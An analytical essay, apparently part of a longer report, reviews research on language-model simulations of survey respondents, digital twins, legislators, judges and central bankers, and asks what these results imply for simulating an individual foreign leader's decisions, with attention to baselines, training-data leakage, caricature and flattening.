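The survey test closest to a leader simulation comes from Taiwan. An analyst typically knows what a leader has said on some subjects and wants to know what he will do about others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models a similar task with ordinary voters, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after the January 2024 elections. For each person, the prompt contained five demographic facts, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the share of the population that chose each option on 14 other questions. The model had to predict the person's answers to those 14 without any training on the survey.

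| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma3, a language model from Google | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss, a language model from OpenAI | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5, a language model from China's Alibaba | 52.1% |
| Statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents | 58.3% |

The best language model came impressively close to a statistical model that had learned from hundreds of people's answers to the same questions, a result Ku and colleagues stress. But every language model also had the population's answers in its prompt, so it could have scored 46.6% without using any information about the individual. Adding twenty-eight facts about what a person thinks raised that score by at most 5.5 points.

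Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. The language models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, a question that party loyalty largely settles. Their lowest accuracy, an average of 23%, was on the central question in Taiwan's politics, the choice between independence and unification with China. Respondents answered that question on a scale from 0 to 10, and Ku and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to the difficulty of predicting an exact point on such a long scale. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained statistical model scored 56% on the same scale.

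### How a correct total can hide wrong individuals

A hypothetical example shows how a model can be accurate about a population but not about the individuals in it. Suppose that 50 of 100 people support a policy, and a model ignores their profiles and assigns each person's view by coin flip. It will count 50 supporters on average, and between 40 and 60 in about 96% of runs, which might satisfy a pollster. But it will be right about each person only half the time, so its answers are useless to someone who needs to know what a particular person thinks.

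The problem doesn't require an even split. If a share p of people support something, and a model assigns support at random at the same rate, its expected accuracy for each person is

p² + (1 − p)²

President Dravik, the invented leader who keeps threatening to close a strait, carries out one threat in ten. A simulation that picked one of his ten threats at random and had him act on it would match his overall record exactly. On average, it would predict 82% of the individual threats correctly, which is worse than the 90% it would get by always predicting that he will do nothing.

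Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, turn this reasoning into a test. They split each person's answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + this person's deviation from it

Shuffling a model's predictions among the respondents leaves every average and distribution the same but removes all the information about individuals. A good aggregate score therefore cannot show that a model has captured any one person. Even a good score on individual answers may not show this, because a model that gives everyone the average answer will be close to most people on most questions.

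Ahn and colleagues applied the test to predictions from four public datasets, including the Brigham Young team's GPT-3 predictions. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. The model's predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people deviated from the average, with the highest figure in the American election survey. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the average answer would have been.

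People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. In one dataset, the same participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Around 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable between the two occasions, but the language model captured only about 9% of what could in principle be predicted.

Of the 61 percentage points that were stable, a person's particular reaction to each question accounted for 54.8, and a general tendency to answer high or low for the other 6.4. If leaders resemble survey respondents in this, which is an assumption, a profile that rates a president as generally cautious is little help in predicting how he will react to a particular naval base.

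With a single leader there is no total to match. An analyst can run a simulated Dravik 100 times and count how often he closes the strait, but on Monday the real strait will be either open or shut. Errors about different people can cancel out in a survey total, but no second president's error will offset a mistake about Dravik. The equivalent of the average survey answer is what most leaders would do in his position, which an analyst can usually estimate without a simulation. She uses the simulation to learn how Dravik would differ from most leaders, and the survey tests show that models are weakest at predicting how individuals differ from the average.

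### Digital twins of ordinary people

Silicon samples' weakness with individuals might only reflect a lack of information, since the models usually get just a few lines about each respondent. Digital twins of ordinary people test that explanation because they use far more information about each person.

The best-known project is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the main measures two weeks later. The researchers then put each person's material into a prompt and had the model answer as that person. They removed survey questions that overlapped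 substantially with the interview.

The repeat session matters because people are inconsistent. Participants gave the same answer to the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, only 79.5% of the time, and it would be unreasonable to expect a twin to match their answers much more often than that. Researchers therefore often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. An earlier version of the work became famous for a score of 85% on this scale. In the revised version, twins built from interviews matched 69.4% of answers, or about 87% of people's own consistency. Twins built from both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, or about 92%.

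The scaled figures overstate how much the twins learned about each person, because giving everyone the most common answer already matches 59.3% of answers, or 75% of people's own consistency. From that baseline, the interview twins closed half the gap to people's own consistency, and the combined twins closed about two thirds. This is still a strong result, and the best evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person beyond what applies to everyone.

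*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with them, covering 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and put the same questions to their digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with each error taken as a fraction of the answer scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and spacing and 0 is no relationship.

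| Information about the person | Exact matches (Park and colleagues) | Accuracy (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported here | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had the demographics, adding the 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy, and random answers already scored 0.629. The correlation improved, but only to 0.2, which is weak, and it was lower still on political questions. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not help, though both are now older models.

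Accuracy and correlation can change independently. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only their demographics answers 3 for both, while a full twin answers 3 and 5. Both models are one point off for each person, but the twin puts the two people in the right order. That would help a company decide which customers to approach first, but an analyst assessing one president has nobody to rank him against and needs the rating itself to be accurate.

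Two further studies qualify these results but do not overturn them. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions. The best of their 60 combinations of model, method and amount of information reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, far above the figure from Peng and colleagues. A user who had to choose one combination in advance would probably get somewhat worse results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same pool of 500-question profiles as Peng and colleagues. Their twins were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate over 17 tasks, depending on the model. Yet most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

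In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins can reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about which people differ from the average. Researchers studying a population can partly correct for this by interviewing some real people and adjusting the simulated results to fit. But Wang and colleagues point out that such corrections cannot create information about individuals that was missing from the predictions. Even the partial correction is unavailable for a foreign president like Dravik, because he is one person and there is no wider population to interview.

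### What rich personal data adds

The results differ less than they seem to, because the twins do best when the personal data bears on the question. The interviews that Park and colleagues conducted covered family, work, religion and politics, as does the General Social Survey. An interview directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about subjects that a personality test barely covers. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within a single dataset, where the model predicted individual differences far better on questions about support for policies than on other questions.

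The relevance of the data also seems to matter more than its volume. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma used digital twins to predict personality scores and found that a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the data on each person. For a leader simulation, this suggests that another thousand speeches may add little if none of them concerns the decision being simulated.

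Even relevant data helped more with predicting what people say than what they do. In the games that Park and colleagues ran, participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. Twins with full two-hour interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than twins with demographics alone, and no better than guessing the average. The twins behaved too much like textbook maximisers of their own earnings. Sharing a few dollars is very different from deciding to close a strait, so this result is only suggestive, but the games were the one part of the study in which people made choices with something at stake.

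Zhang and Ma also used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic and gave the twins the date, the state of the pandemic and recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but their accuracy barely changed. In a crisis, adding recent news to a leader's persona prompt may therefore help less than builders hope, because a model can recognise the news and still give much the same answers.

Simulating a leader has one advantage over simulating the volunteers in these studies, because a model has usually trained on a great deal of text about a famous president and none about an anonymous participant. But the participants talked at length to an interviewer about their own lives, had little reason to mislead the interviewer, and then answered the kind of questions the researchers wanted to predict their answers to. Presidents do not give such interviews to foreign intelligence services,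 and their public statements are partly meant to influence the people trying to predict them.

Researchers can ask survey respondents the same questions again two weeks later, but they can't have a leader face the same crisis twice. Without a second decision, they can't tell how consistent the leader is, or how accurate a simulation of him could be. If the simulation gets a decision wrong, the model may have missed something stable about him, or he may have been close to deciding the other way. Researchers who build digital twins of officials and executives have the same difficulty, though they can compare the twins' decisions with those on record.

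## Do simulated officials match the decisions on record?

No published study appears to have had a model play a sitting head of government and compared its choices with what that person did. Researchers have instead tested simulations of legislators, diplomats, judges, central bankers and company finance chiefs, who decide more often and more openly. These people leave many dated votes or answers, so researchers can count how often a simulation is right.

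The count means little without a baseline. If a simulation is right in a share a of cases and a simple rule is right in a share b, a convenient measure of skill is

skill = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Skill is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one that is only as accurate as the rule, and negative for one that is less accurate. A simulation that correctly predicted the outcome of 92% of President Dravik's threats would have a skill of 0.2, because the rule of always predicting that he will do nothing is right 90% of the time.

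Leakage can also inflate a score. It occurs when the answer to a test was already in the training data, so the model may recall it and not infer it. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the outcomes and is right about a share g of the others. Its measured accuracy is then

m + (1 − m) × g

If each decision has two possible outcomes, a model that has memorized half of the decisions and guesses the rest at random will score 75% on average without being able to predict anything.

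### Legislators

Simulated legislators have earned some of the best scores. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* covers 47 important votes from 2024, in which 710 members made 27,770 individual choices. Each persona gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance of national parties with which the member sits). The prompt also included the speeches the groups' representatives made before the vote, with the names of politicians and parties removed.

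The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each option (for, against or abstain), F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts that option with the share of actual cases it identifies. The weighted score averages these figures by how common each option was. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a rule that always predicts "for" would score 0.666. The model's score is about 38% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, which is a solid result, though the baseline is easy to beat.

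Much of the persona's value came from party labels. In a test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full persona. The simulated parties were slightly more united than the real ones but still had some rebels. Even when the number of rebels is realistic, the simulation may have picked the wrong members. A simulation that mostly follows the party line is also of limited help with a head of government, who often decides that line.

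The models also leaned centre-left. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, much as the centre-left and liberal groups did. With personas, the simulation was most accurate for those groups and the Greens, and least accurate for the far left and the hard right. It almost never predicted an abstention.

To test whether the speeches were swaying the votes, the researchers had a model rewrite each one to argue the opposite side. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, so the personas had considerable influence. But simulated members at the political extremes switched to "against" much more often, while centrists hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models have difficulty maintaining a position far from their own default, although the rewritten speeches may also have differed in length and style. If they are right, a simulated leader with views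 unlike the model's could change course because of how an analyst words the briefing.

Simulations of American legislators scored higher. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) simulated 432 members of the House of Representatives, giving each a profile with biographical details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. Simulated party leaders and committee chairs voted first, and the other members saw their choices. Using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the system predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. The best of five statistical models got 86.5% right when trained on only a fifth of the data. When trained on three fifths, it got 91.7%, compared with 92.1% for the simulation. The language model's main advantage was needing less data, which would matter when simulating a newly elected leader.

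Li and colleagues also checked for leakage. When they replaced names and bill numbers with random numbers, accuracy fell by only one point, to 90.8%. When they swapped the names of legislators with differing views, accuracy was 90.1%. The model evidently relied much more on the profiles than on memorised information about the names. The check is good but incomplete, because a model might still identify a well-known bill from its text. The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes had taken place.

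*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its predictions with a rule that members vote with their party, which neither of the previous two tests does. For each of 13 bills, Llama 3 8B answered 20 questions about the bill by writing posts in the name of each member of Congress, drawing on what the member had posted on Twitter, now X, before the vote. Software then placed members with similar answers close together and predicted each member's vote from the votes of their nearest neighbours.

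The median accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% when the software used only the members' real posts. The retrieved posts contained little about how members would vote, so the model had evidently added something. On some bills, the twins did worse than a rule that predicts everyone will vote with their party. They did better than the rule when party discipline broke down, which is when a prediction is most useful.

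These twins also show that a model can imitate a politician's writing without simulating the politician's decisions. For 16 of 100 members, the generated posts were at least as hard to tell from real ones as two batches of real posts were from each other. But the twins did not generate votes. The vote predictions depended on knowing how colleagues had voted on the same bill, and no colleagues vote on closing the strait before Dravik decides.

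### Diplomats and judges

The UN Security Council provides the closest thing to a voting record in foreign policy. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compiles 17,430 votes by its members on 1,162 draft resolutions between 1994 and 2024. A model reads a draft, plays the representative of one country, and votes for it, votes against it or abstains. Most drafts that reach a vote pass with broad support, so always predicting "for" is a strong baseline. Many of the votes are famous, and nearly all were public long before developers trained today's models.

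Even without these problems, the score would be evidence about governments rather than leaders, because ambassadors vote on instructions from their capitals. The United States had five presidents in those three decades. A more relevant test would be to name the president in the prompt and check whether changing the name changes the predicted votes on the issues where US votes differed between presidents.

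Judges are easier to study individually, but their votes can also be predicted from their colleagues' votes. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on software for settling disputes, describes an older statistical model that correctly predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case and the court's past voting patterns, and ignored what the case was about. The model could not have forecast a case before the court decided it, but its accuracy shows how much a justice's voting record overlaps with those of colleagues.

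The best evidence that a model can pick up an individual judge's outlook comes from dissents. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models a profile of a judge's legal philosophy, built from that judge's past opinions. The profile raised accuracy on dissents by an average of 31.4 percentage points but lowered it on the opinions of the court by 7.9. On those averages, the profile improves overall accuracy only if dissents make up more than about a fifth of the cases. An analyst may still accept lower overall accuracy, since she wants to know when a leader will depart from what others expect. Giving more weight to recent opinions helped most on average, so a leader simulation should probably give a speech from last month more weight than one from 20 years ago.

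Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at imitating a person. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed, though sympathy should make no legal difference. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on another judicial experiment and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, more often than the human judges did.

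Such consistency is useful in a legal assistant but causes errors when a model simulates a human judge. These experiments concerned judges in general, and a detailed persona might restore some human inconsistency. Still, a newer, more capable model will not necessarily simulate a leader better, particularly if the leader bears grudges or makes exceptions for friends.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) also simulates named officials, in this case Supreme Court justices. The model is given a justice's name, the facts and the legal question, and is told to produce that justice's next remark at oral argument. This could help a lawyer rehearse, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict the justice's vote.

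### The US central bank

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, where it raises, holds or cuts its target. Its members give many speeches about how they think, and its choices are public. Three teams have simulated it, with the following results for the direction of each decision:

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | Always "no change" | Repeat the last decision |
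|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFed | 8, in 2018 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| FedSight | 16, in 2023–2024 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Rate index | 32, in 2022–2025 | 22 | 15 | 25 |

The earliest study, *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o mini to play named members of the Federal Open Market Committee, such as Jerome Powell, who chaired it for most of 2018. Each persona described the member's career and personality, along with attitudes that a model had drawn from past speeches and transcripts. The simulated members read economic reports, debated and voted.

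Six of the eight simulated decisions were correct. Predicting "no change" every time would have got four right, and predicting a rise only at meetings with a press conference would have got all eight. In 2018 the chair gave a press conference after every other meeting, and the committee raised rates at exactly those four meetings. An observer could have used this rule in advance, because every rise since 2015 had also come at a meeting with a press conference.

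Accuracy varied by member. The simulated Powell matched the real one 85.7% of the time, but the simulated Raphael Bostic, a regional bank president, matched his real counterpart in only three of eight meetings. The real members voted unanimously throughout the year, so predicting "no change" at every meeting would have matched Bostic's vote in four of the eight.

The Powell score is also hard to trust. The sample persona for his May 2018 meeting includes the line "Viewpoint: Keep interest rates unchanged", which is what the committee decided to do. The simulated members also read an internal staff report that the Federal Reserve releases only after five years, so nobody outside the Fed could have run the same simulation at the time.

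Seok and colleagues suspected leakage as well. They asked the model how car dealers around Cleveland had described demand in late summer 2018, and it answered correctly. To fix this, they told the model to forget what it knew about the meeting, and most of its answer then contradicted the official report. But an instruction does not remove what a model has learned. It may only make the model answer as if it did not know when asked about car dealers, while what it learned still affects its vote.

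*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy, 93.75%, or 15 of 16 meetings. The system got the direction of every decision right and missed only the size of one rate change. It ran on GPT-4o and simulated three invented types of member, such as the "Regional Pragmatist", rather than named people, so its accuracy is little evidence that models can simulate individuals.

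FedSight's inputs also included the probabilities of a rate change implied by futures prices. In the last days before a meeting, these prices usually predict the direction of the decision correctly. The proper baseline is therefore the most likely outcome according to futures prices, but Hou and colleagues compare FedSight with other models and not with the market. GPT-4o's training data also covers at least the first six of the 16 meetings, including all four rises. Hou and colleagues argue that the debate among simulated members makes recall less of a concern, but those members are copies of one model and can all draw on the same training data.

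The most careful of the three tests also produced the least favourable results. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas of 17 current members from a biography and a searchable collection of 24,333 short extracts from their speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts. Before each meeting, the personas received figures for inflation, unemployment and the current rate, and answered 30 questions about monetary policy. Software scored the answers by how strongly they favoured higher rates, and a simple statistical model turned the average score into a prediction.

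The prediction was right for 22 of 32 meetings, a skill of 0.41 relative to "no change" but −0.43 relative to a rule that the committee repeats its last decision. That rule is always wrong when policy changes direction, and the personas predicted two of the seven changes. But they missed all six cuts, and for meetings after GPT-4o mini's training cutoff in late 2023, they did no better than "no change".

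Asking the personas directly how they would vote was less accurate still, at 53%. The personas' language therefore contained information that their stated choices did not, which is a problem for an analyst who simply asks a simulated leader what he will do. The language was better at showing the direction of policy over a longer period. The index moved about nine months ahead of the interest rate, and this pattern held after the cutoff. Similarly, the speeches of heads of government may harden months before their policies do, without revealing when or how the policies will change.

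### Finance chiefs and past presidents

A study of company finance chiefs is much better protected against leakage. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a particular company on a particular date and rate that executive's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared each rating with the executive's actual answer in a survey of American executives run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve, using 6,075 answers from between 2002 and 2025.

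The profile listed the executive's name and job, and the company's industry, size, location and credit rating. The model could search the web but was told not to use anything from after the survey date. If the executive had taken part before, the prompt also included up to 12 earlier answers and the model's own earlier predictions.

Those earlier answers made most of the difference. Graham and colleagues generated predictions for the same 3,594 responses with different parts of the prompt removed:

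| Information in the prompt | Variation in real answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile and web search | 10% |
| Past answers only | 31% |
| Past answers and company profile | 36% |
| Everything | 38% |

The model's ratings still helped to predict the real ones after Graham and colleagues allowed for the executive's previous answer, the company's usual optimism and the general mood that quarter, so the model was not merely repeating old answers. Past answers also kept the simulated executives from becoming too alike. The spread of simulated ratings was 90% as wide as the real spread among executives with past answers, but only 26% as wide among first-time respondents.

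This is good evidence that a model can learn from an individual's record when that record includes earlier answers to the same question. Even a much-studied president has seldom faced the same crisis 12 times, so the 10% in the top row is probably a better guide for a decision without precedent. The survey also measures what executives expect, not what they do. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers about how fast their own company's revenue would grow. Graham and colleagues note that executives know about pending orders and boardroom plans that a model has no access to, much as Dravik knew about his country's debt payment.

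In *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat*, Nour, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o1 model and inaugural addresses from 1789 to 2025 to build 60 simulated presidents. They asked each one what influences the economy, then had other language models guess which president had given each answer. A correct guess shows that an answer sounds like the right president. This suits the study's purpose of exploring political history, but it is not evidence that the simulations can predict a president's decisions.

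### How to keep the answer out of the test

The simplest protection is to test a model on events after its training cutoff. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) does this without role-play. Wu used three models released before the mass layoffs of US government staff in early 2025. For every pair among 123 federal agencies, he asked the models which one people perceived as more liberal, then combined the answers into a score for each agency. Agencies with more liberal scores were more likely to have layoffs, even after he controlled for budget and staff numbers.

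The layoffs happened after the models were trained, so the models could not have remembered them. But Wu chose the question after the layoffs began, when ideology was already a leading explanation, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance. A 2014 expert survey had also predicted the pattern. The models had learned the agencies' public reputations, which in this case helped predict the layoffs.

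Tests of this kind go out of date. Each new model has a later cutoff, so events that were safe for testing its predecessor may be in its training data. Researchers then have to wait for new events, and important ones involving a head of government may take years to occur.

Altering the case is a quicker remedy. Researchers can remove names, as Li and colleagues did, or invent a case that resembles a real one. *Silicon Formalism* uses experimental cases partly because published judgments may be in the training data. But an invented case has no historical outcome, so researchers must ask real decision-makers what they would do. Judges and legislators sometimes agree to take part, but a foreign president will not. If researchers instead remove every detail that identifies his real crises, they may also remove what made him decide as he did.

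Secret answers are less likely to have reached the model in training. The survey that Graham and colleagues used never publishes individual responses, and their contract forbids OpenAI to train on them. The model may still know how the economy later developed, and telling it to ignore that knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will. As evidence that the instruction works, Graham and colleagues point to the survey of early 2020, for which they told the model to ignore anything after 14 February. The simulated executives showed no sudden pessimism, although the model must have learned about the pandemic in training. This result is reassuring but covers only one quarter. An intelligence agency could run a similar test if it held private records of a leader's decisions.

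Leakage can also enter through documents added to a prompt. The Federal Reserve publishes its meeting transcripts five years late but dates each one by its meeting. When Helm and Dassori selected transcripts by that date, their personas had access to material that was still secret at the time, and accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. The same could easily happen with a foreign leader. A memoir, leaked cable or biography published in 2020 may describe a decision made in 2014, and a retrieval system that selects documents by the date of the events would put the answer in the prompt.

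### From votes to decisions for war

The officials in these tests work within structures that make them easier to predict. A legislator belongs to a party and can usually only vote for a bill, vote against it or abstain. A central banker has a legal mandate, a calendar and the same economic data as everyone else. Central bankers also generally try not to surprise investors, so they signal their decisions in advance, whereas a leader planning an attack has good reason to hide it.

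War also raises the problem of representation that Pozniak and Sania identified. Dravik could close the strait, inspect some ships, raise the transit fee, mobilise troops as a bluff or do nothing until spring. If an analyst asks an open question instead of listing a few options, someone has to decide afterwards which answers count as correct.

Because war is rare, even a good score is hard to interpret. Suppose a leader has 200 occasions on which he might use force and does so on four of them. Always predicting that he won't is right 98% of the time. A simulation that correctly predicts two of the four attacks but raises ten false alarms is right only 94% of the time, so its skill relative to that baseline is negative. An analyst might still prefer the simulation, because the baseline never predicts an attack. But only two of the simulation's 12 warnings would be correct, and whether that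 is useful depends on how her government responds to a warning.

Several of the simulations also did badly on unusual choices. The European Parliament models almost never predicted abstentions, and the central bank personas missed every interest rate cut. The main exception is the improvement on judicial dissents, which depended on a substantial record of the judge's own written reasoning. Few leaders publish such candid reasons for going to war, and most have made that decision once or never.

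The results transfer better to a leader's routine choices, such as whether to attend a summit, recall an ambassador, extend a sanctions law or veto a resolution. A leader's coalition, allies and past practice constrain many of these choices, much as a party constrains a legislator. A team could test a simulated Dravik in advance on a hundred such questions, using "he does what he did last time" as the baseline. Beating that baseline would be real evidence that the simulation captured something about him, though he might still decide about a war quite differently than about a summit.

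## Caricature and flattening in simulated people

A simulation can get President Dravik wrong in two opposite ways. Caricature exaggerates the traits he is known for, so that he threatens to close the strait over every slight and brings up old humiliations in a discussion of fishing quotas. Flattening removes what sets him apart, so that he responds as almost any moderate head of government would, with a formal protest and an offer of talks. In an extreme case of flattening, simulated players in a US–China war game behaved much the same whether the prompt described them as pacifists or sociopaths.

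An analyst needs to know whether a simulation is caricatured or flattened, because she would tone down the persona prompt to correct caricature but strengthen it to correct flattening. Both errors can occur in the same answer, as when a model writes a speech full of Dravik's grievances but then has him choose the policy a polite assistant would recommend.

### How to measure caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, turned caricature into something researchers can calculate. On their definition, a caricature must make its subject recognisable, and it must do so by exaggerating the features that distinguish the subject from other people. Their method has three steps:

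1. **Create two defaults.** The model writes about a topic as an unspecified "person", and then writes as the persona with no topic given. The first set of answers shows what the topic brings out, and the second what the persona brings out.
2. **Test whether the persona stands out.** A simple classifier tries to tell the persona's answers on the topic from the default person's. If it does no better than chance, the simulation can't be a caricature and the test stops.
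3. **Measure the exaggeration.** Software finds the words that best separate the two sets of default answers and uses them to define a scale, with text typical of the topic at one end and text typical of the persona at the other. It then works out where the simulation's answers fall.

The final score is

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s is the position on that scale of the persona's answers on the topic, t is the position of the default person's answers on the topic, and p is the position of the persona's answers with no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona's answers on the topic are at the same position as the default person's. A score of 1 means that they are at the same position as the persona's answers with no topic. If the simulated Dravik's answers on fishing quotas gave s = 0.4, with t = 0.1 and p = 0.5, he would score 0.75, so his answers would be three-quarters of the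 way from the default person's answers on quotas to his own answers with no topic.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas, such as "a conservative" or "a Hispanic person", in simulated forum posts and interviews. A classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In the forum posts, GPT-4 exaggerated the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas most. For instance, when the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote mainly about identity.

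Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature. When Cheng and colleagues narrowed the health topic in stages, the caricature decreased. An analyst would therefore do better to ask a simulated Dravik about transit fees for grain ships in March than about relations with Velland.

An important limit of the score is that it compares the model only with itself. Simulated women scored low even though their posts contained obvious gender stereotypes, and some politicians do talk like their own caricatures. Researchers could correct for this by scoring a leader's real speeches on the same scale and checking whether the simulation scores higher than they do, but this would still measure the leader's language rather than his decisions.

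### Groups as outsiders describe them

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants. It covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member of that group would. The models answered in the same roles, 100 times for each group and question.

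This design makes it possible to ask whether a model sounds more like a group's members or like outsiders imitating them. Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity on each model. The table shows how often the model was significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Simulated person | "What is it like to be…?" (24 comparisons) | Political opinions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23 | 15 |
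| With impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary | 16 | 32 |

On political questions, the models also resembled outsiders more than half the time when they played women or members of Generation Z. One simulated person with impaired vision began an answer about immigration by regretting that they could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". But there was no consistent effect for many other groups, or for tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

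Flattening was much more consistent. For nearly every group, model and measure, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

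The same narrowness is one more reason not to treat similar results across repeated runs as certainty about Dravik, although a single president is not a group. Raising the temperature would make the results more varied, but their range would not be a better estimate of what he might do.

These models date from 2023, and current ones may well do better. But Wang and colleagues expected the errors to persist in newer models trained the same way.

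### Why models learn a reputation

People rarely state their identity when they write online. When a sentence mentions a blind person, for example, the writer is often someone else. So when a model learns from such sentences what usually follows the words "blind person", it learns largely how other people describe blind people.

When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black men, probably because people's names often appear beside their own writing. Names may help less in simulating a famous president, because journalists, opponents, biographers and comedians have written most of the sentences that contain his name. The training data includes his speeches, but they are a small share of the text about him, and speechwriters composed many of them to build the reputation that others write about.

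The cause of flattening is less settled. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This is only partly convincing, because a model meets the objective best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A perfectly trained model would therefore keep unusual views at their true frequency. The later tuning that turns a model into an assistant probably contributes more to flattening, which would fit the earlier results on divisive survey questions and the small model's tendency toward diplomacy in Snow Globe.

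If this is right, the training text gives the simulated leader an exaggerated public image, and the tuning then makes his choices more moderate.

The most direct evidence that models learn reputations comes from two studies of famous people. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, had 600 people rate the personalities of 226 public figures, including Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. They then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from the list of numbers GPT-3 uses to represent each name. For public figures left out of its training, the statistical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.88 with the average ratings, depending on the trait, after a correction for noise in the ratings.

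A follow-up, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), simply asked GPT-4 how most people would rate each person. GPT-4's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.76 to 0.87, compared with only 0.56 to 0.66 for a typical human rater, so GPT-4 was closer to public opinion than most individual raters were.

This is an impressive result, but it is evidence about what people think of Putin, not what he is like. The raters judged him from news coverage, which public figures work hard to shape. The ratings also show a strong halo effect. Ratings of a public figure's agreeableness correlated at 0.89 with how much people liked the person, and ratings of emotional stability correlated at 0.75. In the first study's predictions, Kim was among the ten lowest of the 226 for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness.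 All three rankings may be accurate, but a dictator can be thoroughly unpleasant and also patient and careful, and an analyst assessing whether he would start a war needs to distinguish between those traits.

Cao and Kosinski point out that people's judgements of others often reflect real personality, so reputations have some value. But an analyst already knows a leader's reputation, and text that mostly repeats it gives a model little else to work with.

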